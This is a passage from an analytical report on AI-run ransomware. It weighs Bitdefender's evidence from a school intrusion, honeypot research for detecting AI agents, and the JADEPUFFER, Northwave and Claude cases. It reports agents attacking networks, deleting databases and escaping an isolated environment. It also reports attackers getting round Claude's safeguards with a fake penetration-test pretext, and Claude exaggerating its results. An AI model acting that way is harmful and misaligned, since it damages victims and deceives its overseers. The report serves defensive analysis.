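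Investigators have relied on style to infer AI use in other cases, usually with more evidence. CyberScoop reports that the code in the JADEPUFFER operation included plain-language notes explaining its objectives and identifying high-value databases, the kind of annotation that models add by default. A criminal has little reason to write such notes during an attack. Labelled output is a much less pronounced example of the same tendency to annotate.

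Even if a model wrote the scripts, the affiliate could have asked for them in advance and run them by hand. In Baciu's own scheme, that would be closer to an AI-assisted attack than an AI-operated one. The claim that a model was operating during the intrusion therefore depends heavily on the timing.

The joining of the three domains is weaker evidence of an AI model than it may seem. Baciu calls his reading of that episode "interpretation and not a finding", and the fact that such work suits a model does not show that a model did it. A human administrator would also run diagnostic checks and restart the service, because that is how to repair a broken domain trust.

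### What research on detecting agents can offer

Researchers have tried for about two years to tell AI intruders from human ones, mostly with honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers and record what they do. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used a two-part test. First, they planted instructions in the text an intruder would see, such as a request to run a made-up command. They assumed that a simple bot would ignore the instructions and a language model might obey them. Then they measured response time to rule out people. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type.

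Neither fast responses nor compliance with the planted instructions is enough alone to identify an AI model. Most of the ordinary bots that attacked the honeypot also responded in under 1.7 seconds, so speed could rule out a person but not distinguish a model from an ordinary bot. In one session the intruder followed the planted instructions but often left more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a human who had happened to comply, though they did not exclude a slow AI agent.

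By that standard, an intruder who takes 40 to 101 seconds looks human. But the comparison is unfair to Bitdefender, since the test agents ran an older model, GPT-4o, and were answering simple prompts on a decoy. Commands sent to another machine through WMI take time to run, and newer models often spend time reasoning before they answer. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) gives a closer comparison from a real case, in which JADEPUFFER's agent diagnosed a failed login in 31 seconds. An agent could have produced the delays in the school network, but they are not short enough to be evidence of one. The better evidence for Bitdefender's view is that the delays hardly varied with the amount of rewriting.

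The honeypot also gives some idea of how rarely intruders pass both tests. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible AI agents, roughly one in a million. A later, undated count on the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential agents and three that had also passed the timing test. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably automated scanning, so the ratio cannot be applied to ransomware affiliates, who work on one victim for days.

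More recent methods are far more accurate, but under conditions that the school network did not meet. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that withhold credentials until an intruder supplies revealing information. One service prompts the intruder for the name of the model it is running, as if this were an ordinary part of connecting. It then requires written justifications, such as an entry for an operator's log, in which a classifier can recognise a model's habits of wording.

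With both kinds of evidence, the system named the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. With the written text alone, it was right in only about half of them, still far above the 7% expected from guessing. In a smaller test, the researchers told six models to give a false name, and nearly all did. A classifier using only their prose was still right 77% of the time, compared with 81% without that instruction.

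Investigators could in principle compare the scripts from the school network with samples from known models. The nearest precedent is Trace, an earlier system reviewed by Pasquini and colleagues, which identifies models from the commands an agent runs on a honeypot. It named the correct model family in 98% of sessions, but it had only seven models to choose from and one practice scenario, and every intruder was an AI. A classifier of this kind identifies which model was attacking, whereas Bitdefender had to decide whether a model was involved at all. That would require a comparison set that includes human intruders.

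This kind of research also depends on repetition, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which tries to identify the AI agents that visit websites, had each agent carry out the same task 30 times so that the researchers could look for persistent patterns in its timing and choice of actions. Bitdefender had only one intrusion by an unknown attacker, and no reference runs to compare it with.

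A laboratory study gives some support to Bitdefender's reading of the errors. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) tested an agent built on a model small enough to run locally against a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. The agent's common failures included repeating similar commands and getting a tool's syntax wrong, similar to the unchanged PowerShell command and the faulty Veeam call. But the agent also often failed to switch to a different kind of tool after an error, while the attacker in the school network switched after two failed retries. A larger model would probably have managed the switch, so the study is not strong evidence either way.

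### Four explanations compared

One possibility is that the intruder was a skilled person with prepared scripts. A professional attacker could well keep several versions of a remote command ready. Many administrators also troubleshoot by trying the same thing again, making a small correction and then switching to another tool. Pasting a long command takes no longer than pasting a short one, which would explain why larger changes did not bring longer delays. The Veeam error fits this explanation less well, because a practised attacker should have tested the scripts. Numbered revisions also fit less well if the attacker was making them during the intrusion.

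A fixed program that tries a list of methods in order would easily explain the unchanged repeat, because programs often retry once before trying something else. If the program waited a set time before each attempt, the delays should have been almost identical, although they could have varied if some commands took longer to fail. But the programmer would have had to foresee every step. In the JADEPUFFER case, Sysdig tested whether each new command addressed the specific error before it. That test would help here, but the change of "a single call" on 13 September could have been a response to an error or the next item on a list.

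The third possibility is that a person was copying from a chatbot. A person could comfortably make a change this way every forty to a hundred seconds, and the interval would hardly vary with the size of the change because the model does all the writing. Copying would explain the Veeam error and the style of the scripts just as well. Baciu says Bitdefender could not rule this out.

An automated agent would explain the same observations equally well, although the delays were somewhat long for one. In a log of one agent published by Pasquini and colleagues, most requests came four to nine seconds apart, even when the agent had to write a paragraph for each. A slow connection to the target or a model that reasoned at length could explain the longer delays.

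The longer pauses between tasks do little to distinguish the four possibilities, because under each one a person could have been deciding what to do next. Nor are the pauses firm evidence of a person, because agents pause too. In one run in *Say Shibboleth*, an agent connected to the decoy under a false name and made its next attempt to identify itself about two and a half minutes later, with no human directing it.

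### An illustrative calculation

The percentages in the table are invented for a rough calculation of how much each sign contributes. Each is a guess at how often the sign would appear if the explanation at the top of the column were true.

| Sign | Prepared scripts | Fixed program | Copying from a chatbot | Automated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retries after 40 to 101 seconds, whatever the change | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
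| Minutes between tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong port and login for Veeam | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Revisions, labels and confirmation files | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| All four multiplied together | 0.42% | 0.21% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

If the four explanations were equally likely at the start, there would be a 95% chance, given the signs in the table, that a model was involved during the intrusion (the sum of the two right-hand columns). The chance of an automated agent would be about 48%. No sign in the table distinguishes an agent from a person with a chatbot, so the evidence doesn't favor either.

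The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Someone who thought that people with prepared scripts carried out 85% of such intrusions, and gave the other explanations 5% each, would end up with a probability of 63% for a model and 32% for an agent.

Multiplying the rows is also valid only if the signs are independent, and two of them probably are not. If a model wrote the scripts, it probably also wrote the faulty Veeam call, so counting both overstates the evidence. Without the row for script style, the sceptic's figures fall to 46% and 23%.

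Bitdefender's case is weaker if a model wrote the skilled person's prepared scripts. The Veeam error and the style would then be as likely as under the two AI explanations, and only the retry timing would still favour a model working live, by 50% to 20%, or 2.5 to 1. That modest advantage rests on nine retries and an untested assumption about human speed.

Different guesses would give different totals. Under most reasonable guesses, though, the pauses between tasks would add nothing, and the signs that a model wrote something would be stronger than the signs that a model was in control.

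### What would settle the matter

The best evidence would come from the attacker's machine, but Bitdefender could not examine it or identify a model. In July 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described another case, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker's AI agent had accidentally exposed his working directory to the internet. The researchers found session logs, configuration files and the agent's remarks about which targets looked promising. They could identify the model, DeepSeek, and the harness that ran it.

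Those files also allowed Unit 42 to separate the agent's work from the hacker's. The agent had chosen vulnerabilities and looked for targets by itself, but the recovered session ended without a successful break-in. The hacker had carried out the successful attacks manually. An investigator with evidence only from the victims' side would have had great difficulty making this distinction, which Bitdefender tried to make in the school network.

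Companies that host models also keep records. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. If the 3AM affiliate used a hosted model, the provider may have a record of a conversation whose timestamps match the commands of 13 September almost to the second. A model running on the attacker's own computer would leave no such record with a company.

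Stronger evidence can also turn up inside the victim's network. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which investigators observed calls to several AI models at once and found structured text files that agents used to pass information to each other. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker also admitted to using AI. Extortionists may exaggerate, but this admission matched the traces. The attack used more than 50 techniques in under ten hours, which Unit 42 thought would normally take human teams about two weeks. The school intrusion took nine days and shows no similar sign of being sped up.

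Some useful checks may need only the data Bitdefender already has. If the logs record when each command finished, the researchers could subtract the running time from the delays to see how long the attacker took to respond. A person, even one with a chatbot open, would find it very hard to rewrite a command within two seconds of an error. Overlapping retries on several machines would also be evidence against a person copying and pasting, though not against a fixed program. Many harnesses stop waiting for a slow command after a set time, and Pasquini and colleagues could use such behaviour to identify the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. They needed a decoy built for the purpose, but a cluster of pauses at a known time limit would be worth looking for.

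No outside specialist appears to have published an assessment of the case, and Coker's article, the fullest press account, quotes no independent expert. Outside scrutiny would help because a single company's first interpretation can change. After early reports that JADEPUFFER was fully autonomous, Sysdig clarified that a human operator had been involved, according to UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*.

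The missing baseline would be the easiest gap to fill. Researchers could set up a test network with the same fault and recruit experienced penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Some testers would work alone with their usual scripts, others would use a chatbot, and automated agents would attempt the same task. A few dozen runs of each would show how often a person rewrites a failed command in 47 seconds. If testers using only their own scripts did so routinely, the timing would be much weaker evidence that an AI model was involved.

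## Had AI run ransomware attacks before, and will more follow?

Before the school attack, security companies had described ransomware intrusions in which an AI agent did most of the technical work. Sysdig published its report on the JADEPUFFER operation on 1 July 2026, and Northwave described another case five days later. A person was in charge of both. These cases make Bitdefender's forecast for 2027 plausible, but they give little idea of how quickly such attacks will spread.

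### Extortion and espionage with Claude

Anthropic published the earliest detailed accounts. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal let Claude make some decisions, such as which data to take and how much money to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. This was extortion without ransomware, because the criminal threatened to publish the data but did not encrypt anything.

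The Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed that November had about 30 targets, and the attackers broke into a few of them. They got round Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Trend Micro, another security company, describes JADEPUFFER as the same step, but aimed at extortion instead of espionage. But outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account. Arete (2025), a cyber incident response company, noted that the espionage report lacked indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses that defenders can look for in their own networks. Anthropic had more direct evidence of AI use than Bitdefender did, but published less information that others could check.

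### JADEPUFFER

Clark calls JADEPUFFER the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning an extortion operation that a language model drives from start to finish. The attack took place in late June 2026. The attacker got in through a flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building applications on language models. The flaw let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. Clark (2026) notes in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the US cyber agency CISA had already added it to a catalogue of flaws under active attack in May 2025.

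On the Langflow machine, the agent searched for passwords, keys to AI and cloud services, and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's database, tried default passwords on neighbouring systems, and got into one of them. When that system responded in an unexpected format, the agent wrote its next request to handle that format. The agent set up a scheduled task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

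The real target was a separate production server, also open to the internet. It ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password, but Sysdig did not see how it got the password. It then attacked Nacos in several ways, using a flaw from 2021 and a default security key that had been public since 2020.

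The best evidence of autonomy is how the agent responded to a failed login. It had added its own administrator account to Nacos but could not log in, probably because a helper program had failed and left the stored password blank. Twelve seconds after the failed login, the agent tried a default login and prepared a simpler password, which tested two possible causes at once. Nineteen seconds later, it deleted the faulty account and rebuilt it by another method. The next login succeeded, 42 seconds after the first failed.

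Clark argues that a person would need much longer than those 31 seconds to read the error, find the cause and write the 15-line correction. The correction is stronger evidence than the retry timing in the school network, because it clearly dealt with the specific fault.

The agent then encrypted 1,342 configuration items, removed the originals and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once but did not save it or send it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. It also deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data was already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

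Sysdig could not tell whether the model generated the payment address or the operator supplied it. The address appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years.

Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code. The agent also acted on text that someone had planted for it to read, in sessions weeks apart. Clark's mentions of this text and of a "jail" where the agent saved a file suggest that the Langflow machine was a honeypot Sysdig was watching. That would explain why the record is so complete. It would also mean that Sysdig saw the attack on the production server mainly through the code that passed through the honeypot, so the damage there is less certain than the exact figure of 1,342 makes it seem.

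### The person behind JADEPUFFER

Clark's first report emphasised the agent's independence, but in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had chosen the victim, started the operation and set up its servers. The database password probably came from an earlier break-in, and UC Today reports that the person supplied it.

So the agent started with a target and, for the most important machine, a working password. A ransomware affiliate usually has to find or buy both. "End-to-end" fairly describes the technical work between entry and the ransom note, but not the whole crime.

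The operator returned to the same Langflow machine in July with a purpose-built encryptor, ENCFORGE. It targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models and the data used to train them. When the agent failed to download ENCFORGE, it wrote a series of scripts to move the program out of Langflow's isolated environment and onto the host machine. Each script fixed a fault in the previous one, and the agent had a working method in under five and a half minutes.

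ENCFORGE also corrected the worst mistake of the first attack, in June, which had left the operation unable to restore a victim's files even if it was paid. The new program, ready within weeks, protects each encryption key with a second key. The operator presumably holds the matching half, so a victim who paid could in principle recover the files. Clark's follow-up does not establish whether a person or a model wrote the program.

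### The Northwave case

Unlike Bitdefender, Northwave's investigators had a machine that the attacker had used during the intrusion. According to Northwave's *How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain* (2026), it held reports that appeared to come from Claude. The reports described the path of the attack and listed the steps that a Claude agent had carried out under the operator's control. The operator had presented the job as an authorised penetration test, with a document that mentioned a signed contract. The spies in Anthropic's case had used much the same pretext.

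The agent began by mapping the victim's internet-facing systems and suggesting ways in. The attacker used several routes, through weaknesses in public web applications, whereas ransomware crews usually settle on one that works. The agent found passwords for important databases in those applications' configuration files. It then moved through the victim's internal applications and copied out data. The incident affected several cloud environments as well as the victim's own servers.

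Investigators found more than 50 scripts on the affected systems, all created within a few hours. Many contained the victim's machine names, addresses and passwords, so the attacker could not have prepared them in advance. These scripts are a better sign of live AI use than the numbered revisions in the school network, because a person would struggle to write so much tailored code so quickly.

Northwave states that AI executed 95% of the attack, but does not say whether this means 95% of the steps, the commands or the working time. The reports were also the model's own description of its work, and Anthropic had found that Claude could exaggerate its results. The figure is best read as meaning that AI executed nearly all of the attack.

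The reports did not cover the ransomware's deployment. Northwave suggests that Claude refused to deploy it or that the operator preferred to do so by hand. The agent may also have deployed it without writing a report, though its reports on the other steps make that less likely.

### How the cases compare with 3AM

| Case | Entry | What the person did | Damage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
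| Extortion with Claude, 2025 | Several methods, with Claude's help | Directed the campaign and left some decisions to Claude | Data theft from at least 17 organisations | Anthropic's records of the attacker's use |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Flaws that Claude found and tested | Chose the targets and made the critical decisions | A few break-ins among about 30 targets | Anthropic's records of the attackers' use |
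| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | A known flaw in Langflow | Chose the victim, set up servers and probably supplied a password | 1,342 encrypted items and deleted databases | Code that Sysdig captured |
| Northwave's case, 2026 | Several public web applications | Controlled the agent and may have deployed the ransomware | Theft of databases and an attack on cloud and local systems | Reports on a machine the attacker used |
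| 3AM, 2026 | Unknown | Probably chose each task | 37 encrypted machines and 40 stolen files | Timing and style of commands on the victim's network |

The 3AM case has the weakest evidence of AI use in the table and the smallest claimed role for AI. The two are connected, because a model that handles only some retries leaves few traces. Investigators will therefore find small uses of AI harder to prove than large ones, and other small uses have probably gone unnoticed.

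The cases also differ in speed. JADEPUFFER's agent corrected errors within seconds, and Northwave's attacker produced dozens of scripts in hours, while the school intrusion took nine days.

In both JADEPUFFER's return and the 3AM attack, the attacker used a finished encryptor for the last stage. In Northwave's case, the model's reports stop before that stage. Only the first JADEPUFFER attack relied on encryption code that the agent apparently improvised, and in that attack nobody kept the key. Victims pay because they expect to get their files back, so a ransomware group that cannot restore them will soon find it hard to collect ransoms. This favors the hybrid approach, because an affiliate can tolerate a model's mistakes during the intrusion and still use a proven program to encrypt the files.

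### Why criminals might use more AI

According to Coker, Bitdefender argues that attackers can use a model to do repetitive work without needing new skills or more money. An affiliate who already knows how to attack a network therefore risks little by trying it.

How much an affiliate gains depends on the share of the working time that the model saves. If a model takes over a fraction *f* of the hours, the same person can attack 1/(1 − *f*) times as many victims. Suppose, for illustration, that an affiliate spends 12 working hours on each victim:

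- If the model saves only the 15 minutes or so of retries seen on 13 September, *f* is about 0.02, and the affiliate can attack 2% more victims.
- If it also saves all three hours spent joining the domains, *f* is about 0.27, and the affiliate can attack 37% more.
- If it saves 95% of the hours, the affiliate can attack 20 times as many.

The 12 hours are invented, but the calculation shows how sharply the gain rises as the remaining human work shrinks. The AI use that Bitdefender timed would hardly change an affiliate's output. Bitdefender's forecast matters only if affiliates delegate much more to AI, as Northwave's attacker did.

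The formula also assumes that working time is the only limit. Affiliates also need access to networks, and someone has to negotiate with victims and launder the payments. A model that frees ten hours a week helps little if an affiliate has no other network to attack. Time spent checking the model's work reduces the gain further.

*Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that several well-known organisations rejected large ransom demands in the third quarter of 2026. If fewer victims pay, criminals have a stronger reason to cut the cost of each attack, but they also earn less from each additional one.

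Bitdefender's economic argument is about capable crews doing more, while Sysdig argues that AI will let unskilled people attack. Clark writes that people can now run ransomware with little skill if they can pay to run an agent, which costs almost nothing with a stolen AI account. More people could then enter the business.

JADEPUFFER is mixed evidence for the claim about unskilled attackers. Its operator apparently needed little expertise to cause serious damage. But in Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel judged the operator "distinctly unskilled", partly because nobody had stored the decryption keys. Walton also cited the lack of a bitcoin address, although the ransom note did contain one, and it is unclear who owned it. An unskilled attacker with an agent can wreck a database more easily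 than run an extortion business, which depends on being able to return the data.

ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* reaches a similar judgment about the current technology. The security company considered agents' code unreliable and likely to produce broken extortion demands. It had seen a growing criminal trade in chatbots and stolen AI accounts, but no packaged tools for running agentic attacks. Even so, it thought agents were very likely to reshape the work of ransomware affiliates within six to twelve months.

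Ransomware-as-a-service grew because affiliates could use an encryptor without knowing how to write one. A kit that combined a tested encryptor with an AI agent could also let them carry out an intrusion without knowing how to do it themselves. If such kits go on sale, Sysdig's argument will become much stronger. Until then, Bitdefender's is more convincing, because the attackers it describes can recognise and correct a model's mistakes.

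### What the National Cyber Security Centre expects

The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). On the standard scale for British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The NCSC published the forecast in its Annual Review on 3 November, the same day as Bitdefender's report and three weeks before the agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks.

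The NCSC's prediction does not officially support Bitdefender's forecast. One attack on critical infrastructure would make the NCSC right, even if AI remained rare in ransomware. The NCSC also refers to malware, whereas Bitdefender claims that a model helped run an intrusion with existing tools. An attack like the one on the school estate would not count in any case, because the UK does not list education as a critical infrastructure sector.

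The NCSC and Bitdefender do agree on the general direction. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want. Bitdefender takes a similar view of the school attack.

The review's figures show that much of the problem predates AI. Between September 2025 and August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service. *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports the agency's view that AI is making these familiar techniques more efficient.

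The NCSC's larger worry is that AI will find software flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The agency's head, Richard Horne, warned that the number of incidents could rise sharply within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He pointed out that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Yet experts had not seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

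The NCSC's concern is about how attackers get in, while Bitdefender's argument is about what they do afterwards. Bitdefender never found the entry point to the school estate, so the case is not evidence for or against the NCSC's concern. JADEPUFFER fits that concern a little better, but the agent exploited old, publicly known flaws for its operator and did not have to discover anything new.

An earlier NCSC assessment of the period to 2027 made a similar prediction, that the most significant development would probably be the use of AI to find and exploit flaws. Large numbers of newly found flaws are consistent with the prediction about discovery, but the prediction about exploitation depends on criminals using the flaws before defenders patch them. The agency also believes that defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they control their own networks, if they invest in using it.

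### Ransomware figures from the autumn

Ransomware rose sharply in the months around the school attack. The research company Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). Education was among the sectors with significant increases. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives a total of almost 3,000 for the same quarter. Such differences are normal because trackers follow different sources and rely heavily on criminals' own claims.

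Other counts also rose. The security company NCC Group found a 23% increase in the third quarter, according to THE Journal's *Global Ransomware Attacks Rise 23% in Q3* (2026). *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026* (Mooney, 2026) reports an 11% increase for industrial organisations and links the attacks to flaws in edge devices, which connect a network to the internet.

These figures count the victims that criminals claimed and do not separate out attacks that involved AI. A rise of 23% could come from better tools, newly exploited flaws, more criminals or more boasting. Mooney's explanation does not depend on AI, although AI might have helped some attackers exploit the devices.

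According to the security company Check Point, cited in Davison's report, the ten leading groups accounted for less than half of observed activity, a record low, while more ransomware brands claimed victims. This could be because AI is making it easier to start a ransomware business, but it could also be because affiliates are leaving large groups for small ones or old groups are adopting new names. In Britain the market was still fairly concentrated, with two groups responsible for a third of attacks (Woollacott, 2026, *The biggest change in ransomware is not simply that attacks are becoming*).

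There are very few detailed public accounts of AI-run ransomware. JADEPUFFER, Northwave's case, the multi-model attack that Unit 42 investigated and the school intrusion make four, compared with well over 2,000 claimed ransomware attacks in one quarter. The true number of AI-run attacks is surely higher, because most victims never publish an investigation and investigators may not look for AI. But there is no public evidence that AI agents caused the autumn's rise.

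Little new evidence has appeared since October. The most important is the NCSC's report in late November of more AI-assisted attacks, a category much broader than AI-run ransomware. BlackFog, the security company that published Harpur (2026), *2026 Q3 Ransomware Report*, also lists an FBI alert about AI-powered cyberattacks using ARTEX, but the alert's headline does not mention ransomware. No AI-run ransomware attack from those months seems to have received a public analysis as detailed as Sysdig's or Northwave's.

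### Reasons for doubt

Nearly all the evidence for AI-run ransomware comes from companies that sell protection against it. Sysdig's recommendations include the kind of monitoring it sells, and Northwave ends its account with an invitation to buy its services. Companies also get publicity from reporting a striking case, and more if they report it first. But Expel sells protection too, and its reply to Sysdig was much calmer, so a commercial interest does not always lead to alarm.

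The best way to counter this bias is to check what each company published. Sysdig released enough code for other specialists to examine its argument about the failed login. Northwave described its documents in detail but withheld most of their contents, presumably to protect the victim. Bitdefender published timings and a reasoned interpretation, and stated its main limits.

Claims to have found the first AI ransomware have a poor record. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock, which turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Sysdig's claim about JADEPUFFER has held up better, but readers who took it to mean that no person was involved were corrected within days. Bitdefender sensibly limited its claim to its own casework, since Northwave had an earlier case.

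The NCSC also has its own reasons to warn people, although it does not sell security products. Horne's speech called for organisations to spend more on old systems, and the agency announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. This is no reason to dismiss the forecast, but because the agency and security companies both have reasons to issue warnings, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

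Hybrid attacks will probably increase somewhat in 2027, although sceptics are right that criminals using ordinary methods carried out most of the ransomware attacks on record. The agents that made JADEPUFFER's mistakes in June were outdated by the autumn, the cost of running a capable model has been falling quickly, and an affiliate needs only modest savings to make a model worth using.

Bitdefender's forecast is easy to fulfil, however, because the company gave no number and no baseline. It has described one such case, so two in 2027 would count as an increase. Reports may also increase because investigators have started looking for AI. A better measure would be the share of a security company's ransomware investigations that turn up direct evidence of an agent, such as session logs or the model's own reports, provided the company searches the same way each year.

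## Why are schools exposed to ransomware?

Schools hold sensitive records on children and have many users but little money for security. They often share their IT with other schools, so an attacker who breaks into one may reach several. Even so, most schools go through a year without a ransomware attack. In the government's latest survey, between 4% and 5% of secondary schools reported one, and no primary school did.

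### The weaknesses in this estate

Bitdefender's investigation points to three weaknesses in the network that 3AM attacked. The backup system held passwords that an intruder could decrypt, the attacker could reach powerful credentials for three separate domains, and at least one machine had no endpoint agent. The DFIR Report and Sophos found that intruders have exploited similar weaknesses elsewhere.

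Standard questions about security policy would probably have missed all three. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs with the Home Office, 95% of both primary and secondary schools had up-to-date malware protection, and at least 98% restricted administrator rights to specific users. Both answers could have been true of the estate, because a school can have up-to-date malware protection but leave one machine unprotected, or limit administrator rights to three people but store their passwords in a backup system.

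Schools, particularly secondary schools, can easily accumulate unmonitored devices. Just 58% of secondary schools told DSIT that they allowed access only from devices they own, compared with 82% of primary schools and 66% of businesses. Without that restriction, a teacher can connect a personal laptop that lacks the school's security software. Coker does not identify the machine in the 3AM case, so it could just as easily have been a forgotten server.

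Coker also does not describe the estate's budget, staffing or equipment. Shortages of money and staff may have contributed to the break-in, but the evidence of such shortages comes from schools in general.

### Weaknesses that many schools share

*Ransomware Detection for Securing Hybrid Learning Environments in Educational Institutions* (Kampouris and Jenkins, 2026) gives the usual explanation that education combines valuable data with outdated infrastructure and low spending on security. The government's survey supports much of this. Its researchers also interviewed 14 IT and security specialists, six of them in schools. One, at a primary school, said cyber security there "is me". Another could not justify throwing out old computers that could still be upgraded, although new ones would have saved time and been better for security in the long run. A specialist at a secondary school said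 security products had become more expensive while funding had not kept up.

Many schools lack cyber security expertise and hire outside providers, which manage it for 77% of primary schools and 54% of secondary schools. Small schools get specialist help this way, but one company may then have access to many schools' systems. One primary-school interviewee's only requirement of suppliers was "a pleasant telephone manner". Fewer than half of schools had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers in the past year, though the share had risen since the previous survey.

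Slow updating is another common weakness. Only 45% of primary schools and 62% of secondary schools had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days. Old systems make this harder because their makers may no longer issue updates. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a finding that 28% of public-sector IT in 2024 was "risky legacy" technology. That figure covers the whole public sector, so the share in schools may differ.

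A school also has to give accounts to hundreds of people, many of them children. Among secondary schools that had noticed any breach or attack, 10% reported unauthorised access to files or networks by students and 12% by staff, but only 2% by outsiders. Outsiders are harder to spot, so the real gap is probably smaller. Staff can also fall for phishing. One secondary-school interviewee described testing colleagues across a group of schools with fake phishing emails. The share who fell for them had been declining, then jumped from 5% to 17% when the message was about payroll changes.

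It is less clear who is in charge of security. In DSIT's survey, 73% of secondary schools had a governor or senior manager responsible for it. But Dyson (2026), in *1 in 4 secondaries hit by cyber-attacks, but numbers improve*, reports a poll for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, in which teachers at only one school in ten said that leaders were responsible. Both may be accurate, because teachers see who does the job, and interviewees told DSIT that this was usually the most senior IT person, even though the head was ultimately responsible.

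Schools' exposure is better explained by a shortage of IT staff than by carelessness. A secondary school runs a network as large as a medium-sized company's with the IT staff of a small one. DSIT matched its survey answers to the government's "10 Steps to Cyber Security" guidance and found that 14% of primary schools and 23% of secondary schools had acted on all ten steps, compared with 3% of businesses. Schools were also more likely than businesses to have an update policy. The comparison somewhat overstates how well schools do, because most businesses are tiny. Among large businesses, 30% had acted on all ten steps.

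### How groups of schools end up with joined networks

Many state schools in England are academies. Charities called academy trusts (unrelated to domain trusts) run them, often in groups. Elsewhere, a council or a national service may provide IT for many schools, as C2K does in Northern Ireland. Bitdefender's term "school estate" could describe any of these arrangements.

A school that joins a group usually already has its own domain, servers and backups. Moving everything into one central domain would require the group's IT team to rebuild every account and reconnect every computer, ideally during a holiday. Connecting the existing network is quicker. The team sets up a private link between the sites, gives its technicians administrator accounts in the new school's domain and adds the school's servers to a central backup system, which needs their passwords. The domains remain formally separate,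 but a few technicians and one backup server now have access to all of them. The 3AM affiliate may have exploited such an arrangement.

Central management also has advantages, and a rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose ten schools each have one administrator, and each administrator has a 2% chance of losing a password to criminals in a given year. There is then an 18% chance that at least one school is breached, and an average of 0.2 schools are breached a year. If three central administrators with access to every school replace the ten, the chance of any breach falls to about 6% because there are fewer passwords to steal. But each breach exposes all ten schools, so the average rises to about 0.6 schools a year.

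These percentages are invented, but for any small risk, breaches become rarer and much larger. To get back to the original average, the central team would have to cut each administrator's risk to about a third of what it was. A specialist team might well do that, since it can afford training and monitoring that a lone technician cannot. It could also limit each administrator to a few schools, which would reduce the damage from any one stolen password.

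A ransomware attack on one organisation can also affect schools it does not run. In March 2021, ransomware hit the Castle School Education Trust near Bristol, which ran seven schools. According to a post on DataBreaches.net (Dissent, 2021), the attack also affected 17 schools that were maintained by the local authority but relied on the trust's IT infrastructure. More than two-thirds of the affected schools were therefore outside the trust, and their heads had little say over its security.

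### How many schools suffer ransomware?

DSIT published the latest education findings from the government's survey on 30 April 2026. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of state institutions across the UK between August and December 2025. DSIT warns that the education samples are small and unweighted, and that these findings, unlike the survey's results for businesses and charities, are not official statistics.

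| | Primary schools | Secondary schools | Further education colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions surveyed | 273 | 222 | 33 |
| Largest margin of error, in percentage points | ±5.9 | ±6.4 | ±16.2 |
| Noticed any breach or attack in the past 12 months | 49% | 73% | 88% |
| Of those, reported phishing | 90% | 96% | 96% (with universities) |
| Of those, reported ransomware | 0% | 6% | 14% (with universities) |

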